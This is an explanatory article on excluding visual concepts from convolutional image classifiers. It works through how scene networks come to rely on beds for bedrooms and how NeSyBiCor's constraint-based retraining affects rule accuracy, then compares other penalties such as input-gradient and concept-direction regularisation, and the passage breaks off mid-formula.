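# Excluding Concepts from a Convolutional Network's Learning, and the Accuracy Lost When the Concept Is Essential

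## How a convolutional network comes to recognise bedrooms by their beds

Convolutional neural networks sort images into classes such as bedroom, kitchen or street. They learn from labelled examples, and no one specifies which features they should use. A network may therefore depend on a feature that its user would rather it ignored, such as the sky behind a building or the wall behind a desk. Concept exclusion aims to prevent this. The user names a concept, which is a visual feature that can be described in words, and adds a training penalty that discourages the network from learning or using it. In one such method, NeSyBiCor, the user writes these preferences as constraints.

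A problem arises when the excluded concept is the main evidence for a class. A bedroom without its bed can look much like a living room, and a network that cannot use beds may start to confuse the two. Published work supports three answers to how serious this is. The first is that exclusion lowers accuracy little and can even raise it, the second is that the loss is unavoidable when the class depends on the concept, and the third is that a narrower exclusion avoids the loss. These answers come from different lines of work rather than declared camps. They differ on whether other cues can replace the concept, and on whether the concept has really been removed when accuracy holds up. Both questions depend on how a network comes to use beds.

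### Filters and feature maps

AlexNet, an early convolutional network that many of the studies below use, receives a colour photograph of a bedroom as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels. The photograph shows a double bed in the lower half, a lamp on a nightstand, a window and a bare wall. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the network then processes the image. The first layer holds 96 filters, each a small grid of learned weights covering 11 by 11 pixels. The network lays a filter over one patch, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats the calculation. The results form a feature map, a grid of 55 by 55 numbers that shows where the filter's pattern occurs in the photograph. A filter whose weights match horizontal edges gives large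 numbers along the mattress and the window sill, and small ones on the bare wall.

Filters in the second layer do the same sum over the first layer's feature maps instead of the pixels, so they can respond to combinations of edges, such as a fold in a duvet. Pooling layers between convolutional layers shrink the maps by keeping only the largest number in each small neighbourhood. AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer has 256 filters, each with a 13 by 13 map. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) measured how much of an image a filter responds to by covering small patches and recording how the filter's activity changed. The region was about 18 pixels wide after the first layer and about 72 after the last, which is wide enough for a lamp or the end of a bed.

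Further layers combine the last feature maps into one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

### Why scene labels produce object filters

The weights start out random, and training adjusts them to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a single photograph, this is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives to the correct class. If the untrained network gives "bedroom" a probability of 0.2 for a photograph of a bedroom, the loss is about 1.6. If training raises that probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1.

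In a simplified network, each class score is a weighted sum of filter activities. If *a* is the activity of one filter and *y* is the right answer for a class (1 if the photograph belongs to it, 0 if not), a training step changes the weight between that filter and that class in proportion to (*y* − *p*) × *a*, where *p* is now the probability the network gives to that class. On the bedroom photograph, *y* − *p* is 0.8 for the class "bedroom", so the weight between each active filter and that class increases. On a kitchen photograph that the network gives a 0.5 probability of being a bedroom, *y* − *p* is −0.5, so the weights for the active filters decrease. A filter that responds to walls is active in both rooms, and the changes to its weight largely cancel. A filter that responds to beds is active almost only in bedrooms, so its weight keeps increasing, even though no part of the procedure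 refers to beds. The same error also passes back into the filters and shifts them towards patterns that separate the classes.

Such networks are usually trained on the Places dataset. In *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) describe how they collected more than ten million photographs in 434 categories from search engines, then paid workers to check them one category at a time. The standard benchmark, Places365, has 1.8 million training images in 365 categories. Each image is labelled only with its place category, not its contents.

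Object filters still appear. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet on an earlier version of Places, with 2.4 million images in 205 categories. They then showed workers the 60 images that most strongly activated each filter after the last convolutional layer, and the workers named what the images had in common. Fifteen filters responded to buildings and six to lamps, each to a different sort. The researchers also tested whether the objects that emerged were the most common ones or the most useful for identifying scenes. The number of filters per object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object occurs, and 0.84 with the number of scene categories for which it is the best single clue. The higher second correlation fits the account above, in which training rewards features that distinguish classes. The network also learns things other than objects, since 115 of the 256 filters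 matched no object.

A worker's label names a filter only loosely. A stricter check requires images in which someone has marked the position of every bed, and ADE20K is a dataset made for this kind of work. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) describes how a single annotator outlined and named the objects in about 25,000 scenes, using 2,693 names for objects and for background such as sky. A benchmark drawn from the dataset keeps the 150 categories that cover the most pixels. The images also have scene labels, from a list of 1,055 classes according to *Semantic-Aware Scene Recognition* (2019). The outlines still depend on one person's judgement. When the annotator repeated 61 images six months later, they gave 82.4% of the pixels the same name.

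Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, compared filters with object outlines drawn by a segmentation model. For each filter, they marked where its activity was in the top 1%, then divided the overlap between this region and the object by the total area the two covered. In a larger network, VGG-16, trained on Places365, the 512 filters of the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object. One filter matched airplanes, although "airplane" is not a Places365 class. On a separate set of object photographs, a simple threshold on this filter's activity distinguished airplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplanes it identified and the share of other images it correctly rejected.

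Gale and colleagues dispute that such filters should be called object detectors. They found that the most selective filters in AlexNet missed many images of their object, responded to many images without it, or both. The filters they examined in VGG-16 and another network did no better. The two results are compatible. Suppose the airplane filter responds to 85.6% of airplane images and correctly ignores 85.6% of the others. Airplanes make up two of the thousand classes in the test set, so with equal numbers of images per class the filter would still give about 84 false alarms for each airplane it found. Similarly, a "bed filter" only prefers beds, so deleting it to exclude beds may remove other things as well and leave some of the evidence for beds in place.

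### How far the trained network depended on the bed

The evidence for bedrooms comes from another experiment in the 2014 study. Zhou and colleagues started with photographs that their network classified correctly and in which people had already outlined the objects. They repeatedly removed the segment whose loss least reduced the correct class's score, until the network gave a wrong answer. The remaining "minimal image" was roughly the least that the network needed. In the photograph described above, the window might go first, then the wall, then the lamp.

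The trained network relied on beds to recognise bedrooms. The bed remained in 87% of the minimal images of bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Size alone cannot explain this result, because walls are also large but were usually removed. In other classes, different objects usually remained, such as bookcases in bookstores (96%) and paintings in art galleries (81%).

A network trained without beds might still recognise bedrooms. The researchers changed the photographs but did not retrain the network, and the training rule above gives a reason why that network might have learned little from other objects. Once the bed has raised the probability of "bedroom" to 0.95, *y* − *p* is only 0.05, and a nightstand filter gains weight at a sixteenth of the rate it would have at the start. A weak nightstand filter may therefore mean that nightstands are poor evidence, or only that the bed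 had already left little error to correct. The order of removal also affects how important an object appears. When two objects carry the same information, removing the first can have little effect on accuracy, and the remaining one then looks indispensable. Later removal experiments address this more directly.

### Essential and spurious concepts

What a network could use instead of the bed depends on which objects and scenes occur together. Greene (2013), in *Statistics of high-level scene context*, counted this in 3,499 hand-labelled photographs of 16 kinds of scene. Beds appeared in 88% of bedrooms, and 99% of the photographs with a bed were bedrooms. Pillows appeared in 81% of bedrooms, but only 45% of the photographs with a pillow were bedrooms, so a pillow is weaker evidence of a bedroom. If the bedrooms in the minimal-image experiment contained beds as often as Greene's did, the 87%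 survival rate means that nearly every visible bed remained in the minimal image.

People seem to rely on the same two properties: how frequent an object is in a scene and how specific it is to that scene. In *Disentangling diagnostic object properties for human scene categorization*, Wiesmann and Võ (2023) showed volunteers single objects cut out of photographs and asked them to choose among 16 kinds of scene. The volunteers were right 73.3% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing, and they did best with objects that people judged high on both properties.

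A concept is essential to a class if, without it, the remaining evidence in the image no longer identifies the class well. The bed's high counts make it a candidate, but whether it is essential depends on how well the rest of the image identifies a bedroom. Much of what remains is also found in living rooms. In Greene's counts, pillows appear in 81% of bedrooms and 83% of living rooms, lamps in 76% and 68%, and paintings in 64% of each. The nightstand is more distinctive, appearing in 62% of bedrooms and in no other kind of scene. A classifier without beds would have to rely on clues like the nightstand, which is missing from more than a third of bedrooms.

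The figures also depend on which scenes are in the collection. Greene's 16 categories include no hospital rooms, so almost all the beds are in bedrooms. *BORM* (Zhou, Cen and colleagues, 2021) estimated the same kind of probability for 14 rooms and spaces around the home, using a network to find the objects. It put the chance that a scene is a bedroom at 75.2% when it contains both a bed and a lamp.

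A spurious concept is one that appears with a class in the training images but does not necessarily do so elsewhere. The bed can be both spurious and essential. Suppose a firm trains a classifier on photographs of homes, where beds are most of what distinguishes bedrooms from living rooms, and then uses it in a hospital. The classifier mistakes wards for bedrooms because they contain beds. A user who sees only these errors has good reason to exclude beds, but doing so makes the classifier less accurate on homes.

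### Concept directions

A network may not have a single filter that represents the bed, so researchers often look for the concept in the combined activity of a whole layer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the concept activation vector, or concept direction, for this purpose in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*.

A simple example is a layer with only two filters, one that responds most to bedclothes and one that responds most to lamps. Each photograph can be plotted as a point, with bedclothes activity on the horizontal axis and lamp activity on the vertical. Photographs with a bed cluster around (4, 3), since rooms with beds tend to have lamps too, and photographs without one cluster around (1, 1). The concept direction is perpendicular to the straight line that best separates the two clusters, and points towards the bed side. If the clusters are round and equally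 wide, it runs three units across for every two units up.

In a real network the sheet has many more dimensions, and a linear classifier finds the boundary. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 43,264 dimensions, one for each position in each map. Kim and colleagues then measure how much a class score rises when the activations move a small step along the arrow. Even a random set of images yields an arrow, so they repeat the fit, typically 500 times with different comparison images, and discard concepts whose effect on the class is inconsistent.

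The arrow points partly along the lamp axis because beds and lamps often appear together, and a hotel lobby with many lamps and no bed, at (1, 4), lands almost on the dividing line. Kim and colleagues note that the directions of related concepts are often far from perpendicular. Excluding beds by removing their direction from a layer would therefore also remove some of the evidence about lamps.

### What "exclude the bed" can mean

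A user who asks to exclude the bed may want any of three things, and a network can do one of them without doing the others.

The user may want the network's decision not to depend on the bed, so that it stays the same when someone covers the bed in the photograph or swaps it for another. Or the user may want the network to have no filters for beds, so that no feature map lines up with the outlines of beds. Bau and colleagues draw a similar contrast between methods that show which parts of an image a network uses and their own method, which shows which concepts it detects. A network with no bed filter can still use the bed, for instance through filters for folded cloth and wooden slats.

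The strictest form of exclusion requires the network to keep no information about the bed, so that no classifier could tell from its activations whether the photograph contained one. Ignoring the bed's pixels is not enough, because pillows, nightstands and the class label also indicate a bed. In Greene's collection, 88% of bedroom photographs contain a bed, and almost no photographs of other scenes do. A network that identifies bedrooms correctly therefore has information about beds in its output, and could lose it only by ceasing to distinguish bedrooms from other rooms.

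## Excluding concepts with user-written constraints: the NeSyBiCor method

In *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues (2024) describe NeSyBiCor ("neuro-symbolic bias correction"), a method for retraining an image classifier so that its filters stop responding to concepts a user has excluded. During retraining, a penalty pushes filters away from the patterns of an excluded concept, such as sky, and a much weaker reward pulls them towards the patterns of a desired one, such as sand. The researchers caution at the end of the paper that excluding beds could make a network worse at recognising bedrooms. However, they did not test this, and the accuracies they report are for a set of rules extracted from the network, not for the network itself.

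### How NeSyFOLD turns filters into rules

Before excluding a concept, a user has to find out which concepts the network relies on. NeSyBiCor gets this information from *NeSyFOLD*, an earlier method by the same group (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024). *NeSyFOLD* replaces the last layers of a trained network with a rule-set, a list of if-then rules that a person can read.

NeSyFOLD starts by reducing each feature map to one number, the norm. It squares every value in the map, adds up the squares and takes the square root. The norm is large when the filter responds strongly somewhere in the photograph. NeSyFOLD then treats the filter as on if the norm exceeds a threshold, and as off otherwise. In the NeSyFOLD experiments, the threshold for each filter was

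threshold = 0.6 × (mean norm) + 0.7 × (standard deviation of the norms),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the training images. Suppose a bed filter has a mean norm of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. Its threshold is 9.5, so a norm of 9.4 counts as "no bed", while norms of 9.6 and 30 both count simply as "bed". In VGG-16, each photograph becomes a row of 512 zeros and ones, one for each filter.

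A rule-learning algorithm called FOLD-SE-M takes these rows and the correct classes as input. It looks for a rule that covers many photographs of one class and few of any other. Some photographs of other classes usually still fit the rule, so the algorithm swaps the two groups and learns exceptions, then exceptions to the exceptions if needed. The textbook example is that birds fly unless they are penguins. One setting limits the number of false positives per true positive, and another sets the minimum number of training images a rule must cover. The finished rules form an ordered list, and the first rule that applies determines the predicted class.

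At this stage the rules refer to filters by number. To name a filter, NeSyFOLD finds the ten images that activate it most, enlarges its feature map to cover each image and compares the active region with the object outlines in ADE20K. It then calculates how much of the region each object fills. If cabinets score 0.5, doors 0.4 and drawers 0.1, and the user accepts labels within 0.1 of the best, NeSyFOLD names the filter "cabinets1_door1". The digits only distinguish filters that share a name.

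For a network trained on bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, one of the resulting rules was that a photograph shows a bedroom if the filter "bed5" is on, unless "wall7_sink3" and "sink1_toilet1_wall4" are both on. The full rule-set used nine bed filters.

Replacing the last layers with rules lowers accuracy even when no concept is excluded. In the NeSyFOLD paper, Padalkar and colleagues trained networks that classified 94% of test images of these three rooms correctly, while the extracted rules were correct on 84%, averaged over five runs. With ten kinds of room, the network was correct on 70% of images and the rules on 42%, and the rules gave the same answer as the network on only 46% of images, a measure called fidelity.

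### The user's lists of concepts

After reading the rule-set, the user writes two lists for each class, one of concepts that should count as evidence for it and one of concepts that should not. NeSyBiCor treats the lists as constraints on the rules. Padalkar and colleagues wrote the lists for their experiments, which used eight classes from the Places dataset. The table arranges these lists by concept.

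| Concept | Excluded as evidence for | Desired as evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Building | desert road, forest road, driveway | street |
| Tree | street, highway | forest road |
| Sky | desert road, forest road, street, driveway, highway | – |
| Wall | bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | – |
| Floor | bathroom, bedroom | – |
| Cabinet | kitchen | – |
| Bed | – | bedroom |
| Sink | – | bathroom, kitchen |
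| Toilet | – | bathroom |
| Work surface, range | – | kitchen |
| Ground, sand, desert | – | desert road |
| House | – | driveway |
| Road | – | highway |

The constraints cover only positive evidence, so the rules can still depend on the absence of an excluded concept. One of the original rules for telling streets from desert roads tested for the absence of a road, and the researchers did not count this as using roads to recognise streets.

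### From a word to a vector

The network can't process the word "sky", so NeSyBiCor represents it as a vector of numbers. For the desert road class, it selects every filter that has "sky" in its label and counts as positive evidence for the class. The paper gives an example with two such filters and suggests that one might respond to clear blue sky and the other to evening sky. For each filter, the method finds the ten training images that activate it most, flattens each feature map into a list of numbers, and averages the ten lists. The concept vector for sky is the mean of the two filters' averages.

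This vector differs from the concept direction that Kim and colleagues introduced, which has one number for each position in each filter's map and so distinguishes between a bed filter and a lamp filter that respond in the same place. NeSyBiCor's vector has only one number for each position. For VGG-16, whose last convolutional layer produces 14 by 14 maps, that is 196 numbers. They show where in a photograph the sky filters tend to respond, but not which filters are responding.

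A concept gets a vector only if a filter with its name appears in the rule-set. If the user excludes roads as evidence for streets but no rule uses them that way, there is nothing to average into a vector, so the penalty initially does not cover roads.

### The semantic similarity loss

NeSyBiCor retrains the network on the sum of two losses. One is the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The other is the semantic similarity loss:

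L = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ 0.05 × Σ_b cos(rᵢⱼ, r_b) − 0.001 × Σ_g cos(rᵢⱼ, r_g) ]

Here rᵢⱼ is the feature map of filter *j* on image *i*, written out as a vector. The vectors r_b belong to the excluded concepts and the vectors r_g to the desired ones. Cosine similarity, cos, multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths. VGG-16 sets negative values in its feature maps to zero, so the similarity runs from 0, when two maps are active in entirely different places, to 1, when they have the same pattern of activity. The researchers chose the two weights, 0.05 and 0.001, using a validation set.

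Suppose, for example, that a user excludes beds and lists lamps as desired, and that the network's maps have four positions: upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right. The bed vector is (0, 0, 4, 3), because beds fill the lower half of most photographs, and the lamp vector is (0, 3, 0, 4). On one photograph, a filter produces the map (0, 0, 3, 4). Each of these vectors has a Euclidean length of 5. The filter's similarity to the bed vector is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, and its similarity to the lamp vector is (4 × 4) / 25 = 0.64. The filter adds 0.05 × 0.96 − 0.001 × 0.64, or about 0.047, to the loss.

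Suppose training changes the filter so that its map becomes (0, 4, 0, 3). The similarity to beds falls to 0.36, the similarity to lamps rises to 0.96, and the contribution to the loss drops to about 0.017. Almost all of this drop, 0.0300 out of 0.0303, comes from the lower similarity to beds. Halving the filter's activity everywhere would have left the contribution unchanged, because cosine similarity ignores overall strength.

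A weakness of this calculation is that it doesn't establish that the filter responds to beds. Rugs lie where beds stand, so a rug filter could produce the same map, (0, 0, 3, 4), and receive the same penalty. A bed filter would receive little penalty on a photograph with the bed in an unusual place. Excluding beds this way could therefore cause collateral damage, meaning harm to other features that the task needs. Padalkar and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

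Even with a weight of 0.05, the penalty can also be large, because the formula sums it over every filter and the last layer has 512. If the filters' average similarity to one excluded concept were 0.3, that concept would add about 7.7 to the loss for a single photograph. By comparison, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.1 for a photograph classified correctly with 90% confidence. These figures do not show that the penalty dominates training, which responds to how quickly each term changes rather than to its size. The NeSyBiCor paper argues that tuning the weights kept the influence on cross-entropy small, and cites its accuracy results as evidence.

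### One list for all classes

In the table of concepts, buildings are excluded for desert roads but desired for streets, and one experiment trained a network on just those two classes. Trees create the same conflict between streets and forest roads. A loss that used each image's class could penalise building filters only on photographs of desert roads.

The formula in the journal version, published under the same title (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2025), has no such distinction. The method calculates concept vectors separately for each class, so "building" can have one vector from the filters that support "desert road" and another from those that support "street". The loss then compares every filter on every image with all the excluded and desired vectors, whichever class they came from. Taken literally, the formula penalises a filter that responds to buildings in a photograph of a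 street if the filter's map resembles the building vector from desert roads. If the two building vectors were identical, the penalty would outweigh the reward by 50 to 1.

The conflict arises only if the rule-set contains building filters for desert roads, and the code could handle classes separately even though the formula does not. As written, the loss excludes a concept from the whole network. A user could write a constraint that beds should count as evidence for bedrooms but not for hospital wards, but the loss would not preserve that distinction.

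### Recalibrating the vectors

The penalty can push a filter from one version of a concept to another. After the filters move away from clear and evening skies, some may begin to respond to dense cloud, which separates desert roads from streets just as well. The original sky vector does not describe this new pattern. The network may also start to use an excluded concept that had no vector, such as roads for the class "street".

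To deal with this, NeSyBiCor pauses training every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images), extracts a new rule-set and recalculates the concept vectors. It then averages each new vector with the old one. In the experiments, the researchers retrained for 50 epochs and recalibrated every five.

If each recalibration averages the existing vector and the new one with equal weight, the original vector's weight halves each time and is only 1/512 after nine recalibrations. The penalty then barely accounts for the patterns that the filters avoided early on, and a filter could return to one of them until the next recalibration detects it.

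### What happened to the rules

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on six subsets of Places, three with two classes and three with three classes. Each class had 4,000 training images and 1,000 test images. For each subset, they took a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, trained it for 100 epochs and extracted its rules. They then retrained the network with the constraints, extracted the rules again and compared the two rule-sets.

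They measured accuracy and fidelity on the test images. They also recorded the share of training images whose classification involved an excluded concept at any step of the rules. For the remaining training images, they checked whether the classification involved a desired concept. The table gives all figures before and after retraining, in per cent except for the last column.

| Classes | Rule-set accuracy | Fidelity | Decisions using an excluded concept | Decisions using a desired concept | Number of filters in the rules |
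|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 86 → 78 | 87 → 74 | 66 → 47 | 33 → 53 | 24 → 7 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 91 → 93 | 93 → 86 | 36 → 1 | 57 → 99 | 16 → 6 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 79 → 74 | 82 → 78 | 67 → 29 | 30 → 57 | 30 → 12 |
| Bathroom, bedroom | 92 → 93 | 92 → 88 | 11 → 0 | 82 → 60 | 14 → 4 |
| Desert road, street | 97 → 97 | 97 → 96 | 46 → 0 | 47 → 95 | 9 → 4 |
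| Desert road, highway | 86 → 86 | 91 → 77 | 46 → 36 | 47 → 29 | 18 → 6 |
| Average | 89 → 87 | 90 → 83 | 45 → 19 | 49 → 66 | 18.5 → 6.5 |

On average, the rules' accuracy fell by two points, which the abstract describes as a minimal sacrifice, and they used excluded concepts less than half as often. Accuracy held steady or rose slightly on four subsets but fell by five and eight points on the other two. The eight-point loss was on the three rooms, where it meant about 660 errors on 3,000 test images instead of 420.

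The paper gives one result per subset and doesn't report the spread between runs. In the NeSyFOLD experiments, rule-set accuracy on the same three rooms varied by about three points over five runs. The eight-point loss is therefore probably too large to be chance, but gains of one or two points are weak evidence of improvement. The researchers also compared the retrained network with the original, not with one trained for another 50 epochs on cross-entropy alone, so the extra training may account for part of any difference.

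The authors suggest that filters learn alternatives more easily when there are fewer classes to separate, and they expect this to get harder as classes are added. The two-class subsets fit this explanation, since none of them lost accuracy. With two classes, the absence of one class's objects is enough to identify the other. After retraining, one of the rules for telling bedrooms from bathrooms was that a room without a sink is a bedroom. That rule would fail once the network also had to recognise living rooms. The three road classes fit the explanation less well, because they gained accuracy.

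In the three subsets where the rules almost stopped using excluded concepts, accuracy did not fall. In the two subsets that lost accuracy, the rules still used excluded concepts in 47% and 29% of decisions. The most complete exclusions therefore did not cause the largest losses, as would be expected if exclusion always reduced accuracy. Some concepts may have had good substitutes, so the network could drop them without losing accuracy. Others may have been essential, with no good substitute, so the rules kept using them and became less accurate as the penalty degraded their filters. Six subsets are too few to establish this, and the pair of desert roads and highways is an exception, since the rules there still used excluded concepts in 36% of decisions without losing accuracy.

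Padalkar and colleagues also note that a loss of accuracy on these images could come with a gain on images from another source, where walls or skies might mislead the network. They did not test the rules on such images.

### How much the rules reveal about the network

The paper does not report the network's own accuracy after retraining, which matters to a user who keeps its final layers, but the other figures set limits on it. After retraining on the three rooms, the rules classified about 78% of test images correctly and matched the network's output on 74%. In the worst case, the rules were right and the network wrong on all 26% of images where they differed, so the network's accuracy would be 52%. In the best case, the network was right on the 22% that the rules got wrong and wrong on the remaining 4% where they differed, so its accuracy would be 96%. The same reasoning gives a range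 of 73% to 99% before retraining. The results are therefore compatible with either a severe loss of accuracy in the network or no loss.

For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the limits suggest that the network became less accurate as the rules became more accurate. Rule-set accuracy rose from 91% to 93%, but with a fidelity of 86%, the retrained network could have been at most about 93% accurate. In the NeSyFOLD paper, networks trained on the same three classes with the same settings reached 96%. If the NeSyBiCor network started from a similar level, retraining lowered its accuracy by at least about three points. The figures come close to settling how retraining affected the network's accuracy only for desert roads and streets, where they put the retrained network between 93% and 99%.

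In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the group later attributed the gap between rules and networks mainly to converting filters to on or off after training. Training adjusts the filters to give useful continuous values to the final layers, and the conversion discards most of this detail. Even with an earlier technique that tied each class to a small number of filters, the rules were on average 12 points less accurate than the network across seven datasets.

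To fix this, the researchers make the filters nearly binary during training. They assign a few filters to each class, five in the smaller datasets. A new loss pushes a class's filters above their thresholds on images of that class and pushes all other filters below theirs. In the best version, which assigned the filters at random, the average gap shrank to about three points. On bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, the rules reached 95% accuracy and the network 94%.

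In one test in the sparse-filter paper, Padalkar and colleagues trained a network with only the new loss, omitting the cross-entropy loss that trains the final layers to classify. On the three rooms, the network was right 33% of the time, no better than guessing, while the rules extracted from its filters were right 86% of the time. Filters can therefore hold enough information to identify a room even when the final layers don't use it, so an accurate rule-set doesn't guarantee an accurate network.

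The drop from 86% to 78% in the NeSyBiCor experiment could thus have two causes. The network may have lost information about the rooms, or it may have kept the information in a form that on-or-off filters capture less well. Fidelity also fell from 87% to 74%, which suggests that the conversion was at least part of the cause. Repeating the experiment with nearly binary filters would help separate the two causes, but the sparse-filter paper does not combine its loss function with excluded concepts.

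### The warning about beds

In the closing section of the NeSyBiCor paper, Padalkar and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall if the user chooses inappropriate concepts or "essential concepts that are crucial for the CNN" to classify well. For example, if a user excludes beds, the filters will avoid learning what beds look like. Most bedroom images feature a bed, so "there might not be other features that could help the CNN distinguish" bedrooms from other images. They plan to look for ways to maintain accuracy in such cases. The journal version repeats the passage.

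This warning is a conjecture, as the word "might" shows. In every experiment with bedrooms, the bed was a desired concept, so the method rewarded filters for resembling it. After retraining on the three rooms, the only rules that led to "bedroom" relied on bed filters. The warning also concerns the network's accuracy, which was not reported for the experiments.

The experiments came closest to excluding an essential concept with cabinets in kitchens. Before retraining, all three kitchen rules relied on a cabinet filter, much as the bedroom rules relied on bed filters. The researchers excluded cabinets and walls, and listed work surfaces, ranges and sinks as desired. None of the desired objects replaced the cabinet. After retraining, the only kitchen rule used a filter labelled "cabinet2_wall2", which combines both excluded concepts.

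A comparison of two of the subsets supports the view that this mattered. With only bathrooms and bedrooms, the rules lost no accuracy when walls and floors were excluded, and they stopped using the excluded concepts. In the subset that added kitchens, where cabinets were also excluded, the rules lost eight points of accuracy, as one would expect if cabinets were essential to kitchens. This is weak evidence, because a third class makes the task harder anyway and the paper does not show how the errors were divided among the rooms. The result also does not show that ranges and sinks are poor evidence for kitchens. The method did little to help filters for desired concepts develop, because the reward for those concepts was only a fiftieth of the penalty.

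The group's 2025 papers do not revisit the question of essential concepts, but they give further signs that classifiers rely strongly on beds to recognize bedrooms. In the sparse-filter experiments, the leading filter for bedrooms responded to beds even when the researchers had assigned filters to classes at random. In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) found an even simpler dependence in a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to every other instead of sliding filters across the image. They replaced its final layer with 128 units trained to be almost entirely on or off, and extracted rules from these units in the usual way.

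The rules averaged 98% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with about 93% for an ordinary vision transformer, so using rules does not necessarily reduce accuracy. Three rules were enough to classify the three rooms with 99% accuracy. If the bed unit is on, the room is a bedroom. Otherwise, if a unit for kitchen objects such as refrigerators and ranges is off, the room is a bathroom. If neither rule applies and a refrigerator unit is on, the room is a kitchen. The labels of the last two units are loose because both responded to a mixture of things, but the bed unit responded consistently to beds.

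Without the bed rule, the next rule in this list would classify nearly all the bedrooms as bathrooms, because they contain no kitchen objects. With equal numbers of each room, accuracy would fall from 99% to about 66% if the classifier learned nothing to replace the bed. Retraining could recover some of the loss by finding other signs of a bedroom, but Padalkar and Gupta leave bias correction in vision transformers to future work.

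## Other training penalties, and the case that exclusion can raise accuracy

The NeSyBiCor experiments tested exclusion on photographs from the same collection as the training images. Walls and skies appear with the same classes in both sets, so a network that ignores them loses a useful clue. But exclusion can raise accuracy on photographs in which the clue is misleading, and that accuracy matters more if the network will later process such photographs. Several research groups have tested this with penalties that differ from NeSyBiCor's.

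### Which test images should count

The choice of test images can change the measured accuracy of the same network by more than 40 percentage points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals. One hospital's images are pinker and the other's more purple, and they selected the training images so that colour matched the diagnosis in 98% of cases. The network was right 99% of the time on validation images with the same match. On a test set with equal numbers of each combination of colour and diagnosis, it was right 55.3% of the time, little better than guessing.

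Suppose a second network ignored colour and diagnosed 80% of images correctly from the tissue alone. It would score 19 points lower than the first network on the validation images but about 25 points higher on the balanced test set. Anyone who tuned the exclusion on the validation images would conclude that the network should keep using colour.

Delzer and Bender therefore compute accuracy separately for each combination of class and spurious concept, then average the results. They argue that ordinary accuracy mostly reflects the common combinations, in which the spurious concept helps. A network that is accurate overall can still fail on the rare ones. The tissue classifier was right only 9.2% of the time on its worst combination.

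An average that weights every combination equally isn't neutral either. If the classifier only ever processed images from those two hospitals, in the same proportions, colour would remain informative and the 99% would fairly describe its overall performance. The balanced test is the better guide when the hospitals change their equipment, when a new hospital adopts the classifier, or when errors on a rare combination are especially harmful. Whether exclusion improves accuracy therefore depends partly on where the network will be used.

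### Penalising sensitivity to part of the image

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced the oldest of the penalties, Right for the Right Reasons, in 2017. The user marks the part of each training image that the network should ignore. The penalty grows with the input gradient in that region, which measures how much the output would change if those pixels changed slightly. CDEP, which Rieger, Singh and colleagues published in 2020, similarly penalises the importance that an explanation technique assigns to unwanted features.

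Marking thousands of images by hand is slow. Posada-Moreno and Trimpe (2024), in *Closing the Loop with Concept Regularization*, reduce the work to one judgement per concept. Their method, CoRe, first runs a program that finds recurring visual concepts in a trained network and locates them in every image. The user inspects the concepts and says which ones should matter less. The network, or a new one, then trains with the penalty

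L = Σ_c ‖∇ₓ g(f(x)) ⊙ m_c‖ / ‖m_c‖

where f(x) is the network's output for image x, and g combines the differences between the class scores into a single number. The gradient ∇ₓ shows how each pixel affects that number. The mask m_c marks where concept c appears, the symbol ⊙ multiplies the gradient and the mask pixel by pixel, and the double bars denote Euclidean length.

If a bed covers the last two pixels of a four-pixel image, the mask is (0, 0, 1, 1). If the gradient is (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.8), its length inside the mask is 1 and the penalty is 1/√2, or about 0.71. If retraining changes the gradient to (0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0), the penalty drops to about 0.07, and the output responds mostly to the pixels outside the bed.

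Posada-Moreno and Trimpe tried this on photographs of metal castings, to which they had added a red mark that revealed the class. The real evidence of a defect was pinholes in the metal. After retraining, the importance score fell from 0.44 to 0.10 for the mark and from 1.00 to zero for the halo around it, and rose from 0.81 to 1.00 for the pinholes. When they trained a network from scratch, the halo still had a score of 0.51. These preliminary results show a change in what the network responds to, but they don't include accuracies, so we can't tell from them whether it classified castings any better.

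Input gradients also have two weaknesses as a way of excluding a concept. First, they describe only the effect of small changes to the pixels. If a network's score jumps once enough of a bed is visible, its gradient could be near zero on both sides of the jump even though the network depends on the bed. Second, the concept must have a location in the image. A change in brightness, unlike a bed, covers the whole image, and a mask over the whole image penalises the useful pixels too.

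### Penalising sensitivity along a concept direction

A concept direction removes the need for a mask. Gupta, Saini and Narayanan (2023), in *Concept Distillation*, fine-tune a trained network with the penalty

L_C = |cos(∇L, v)|

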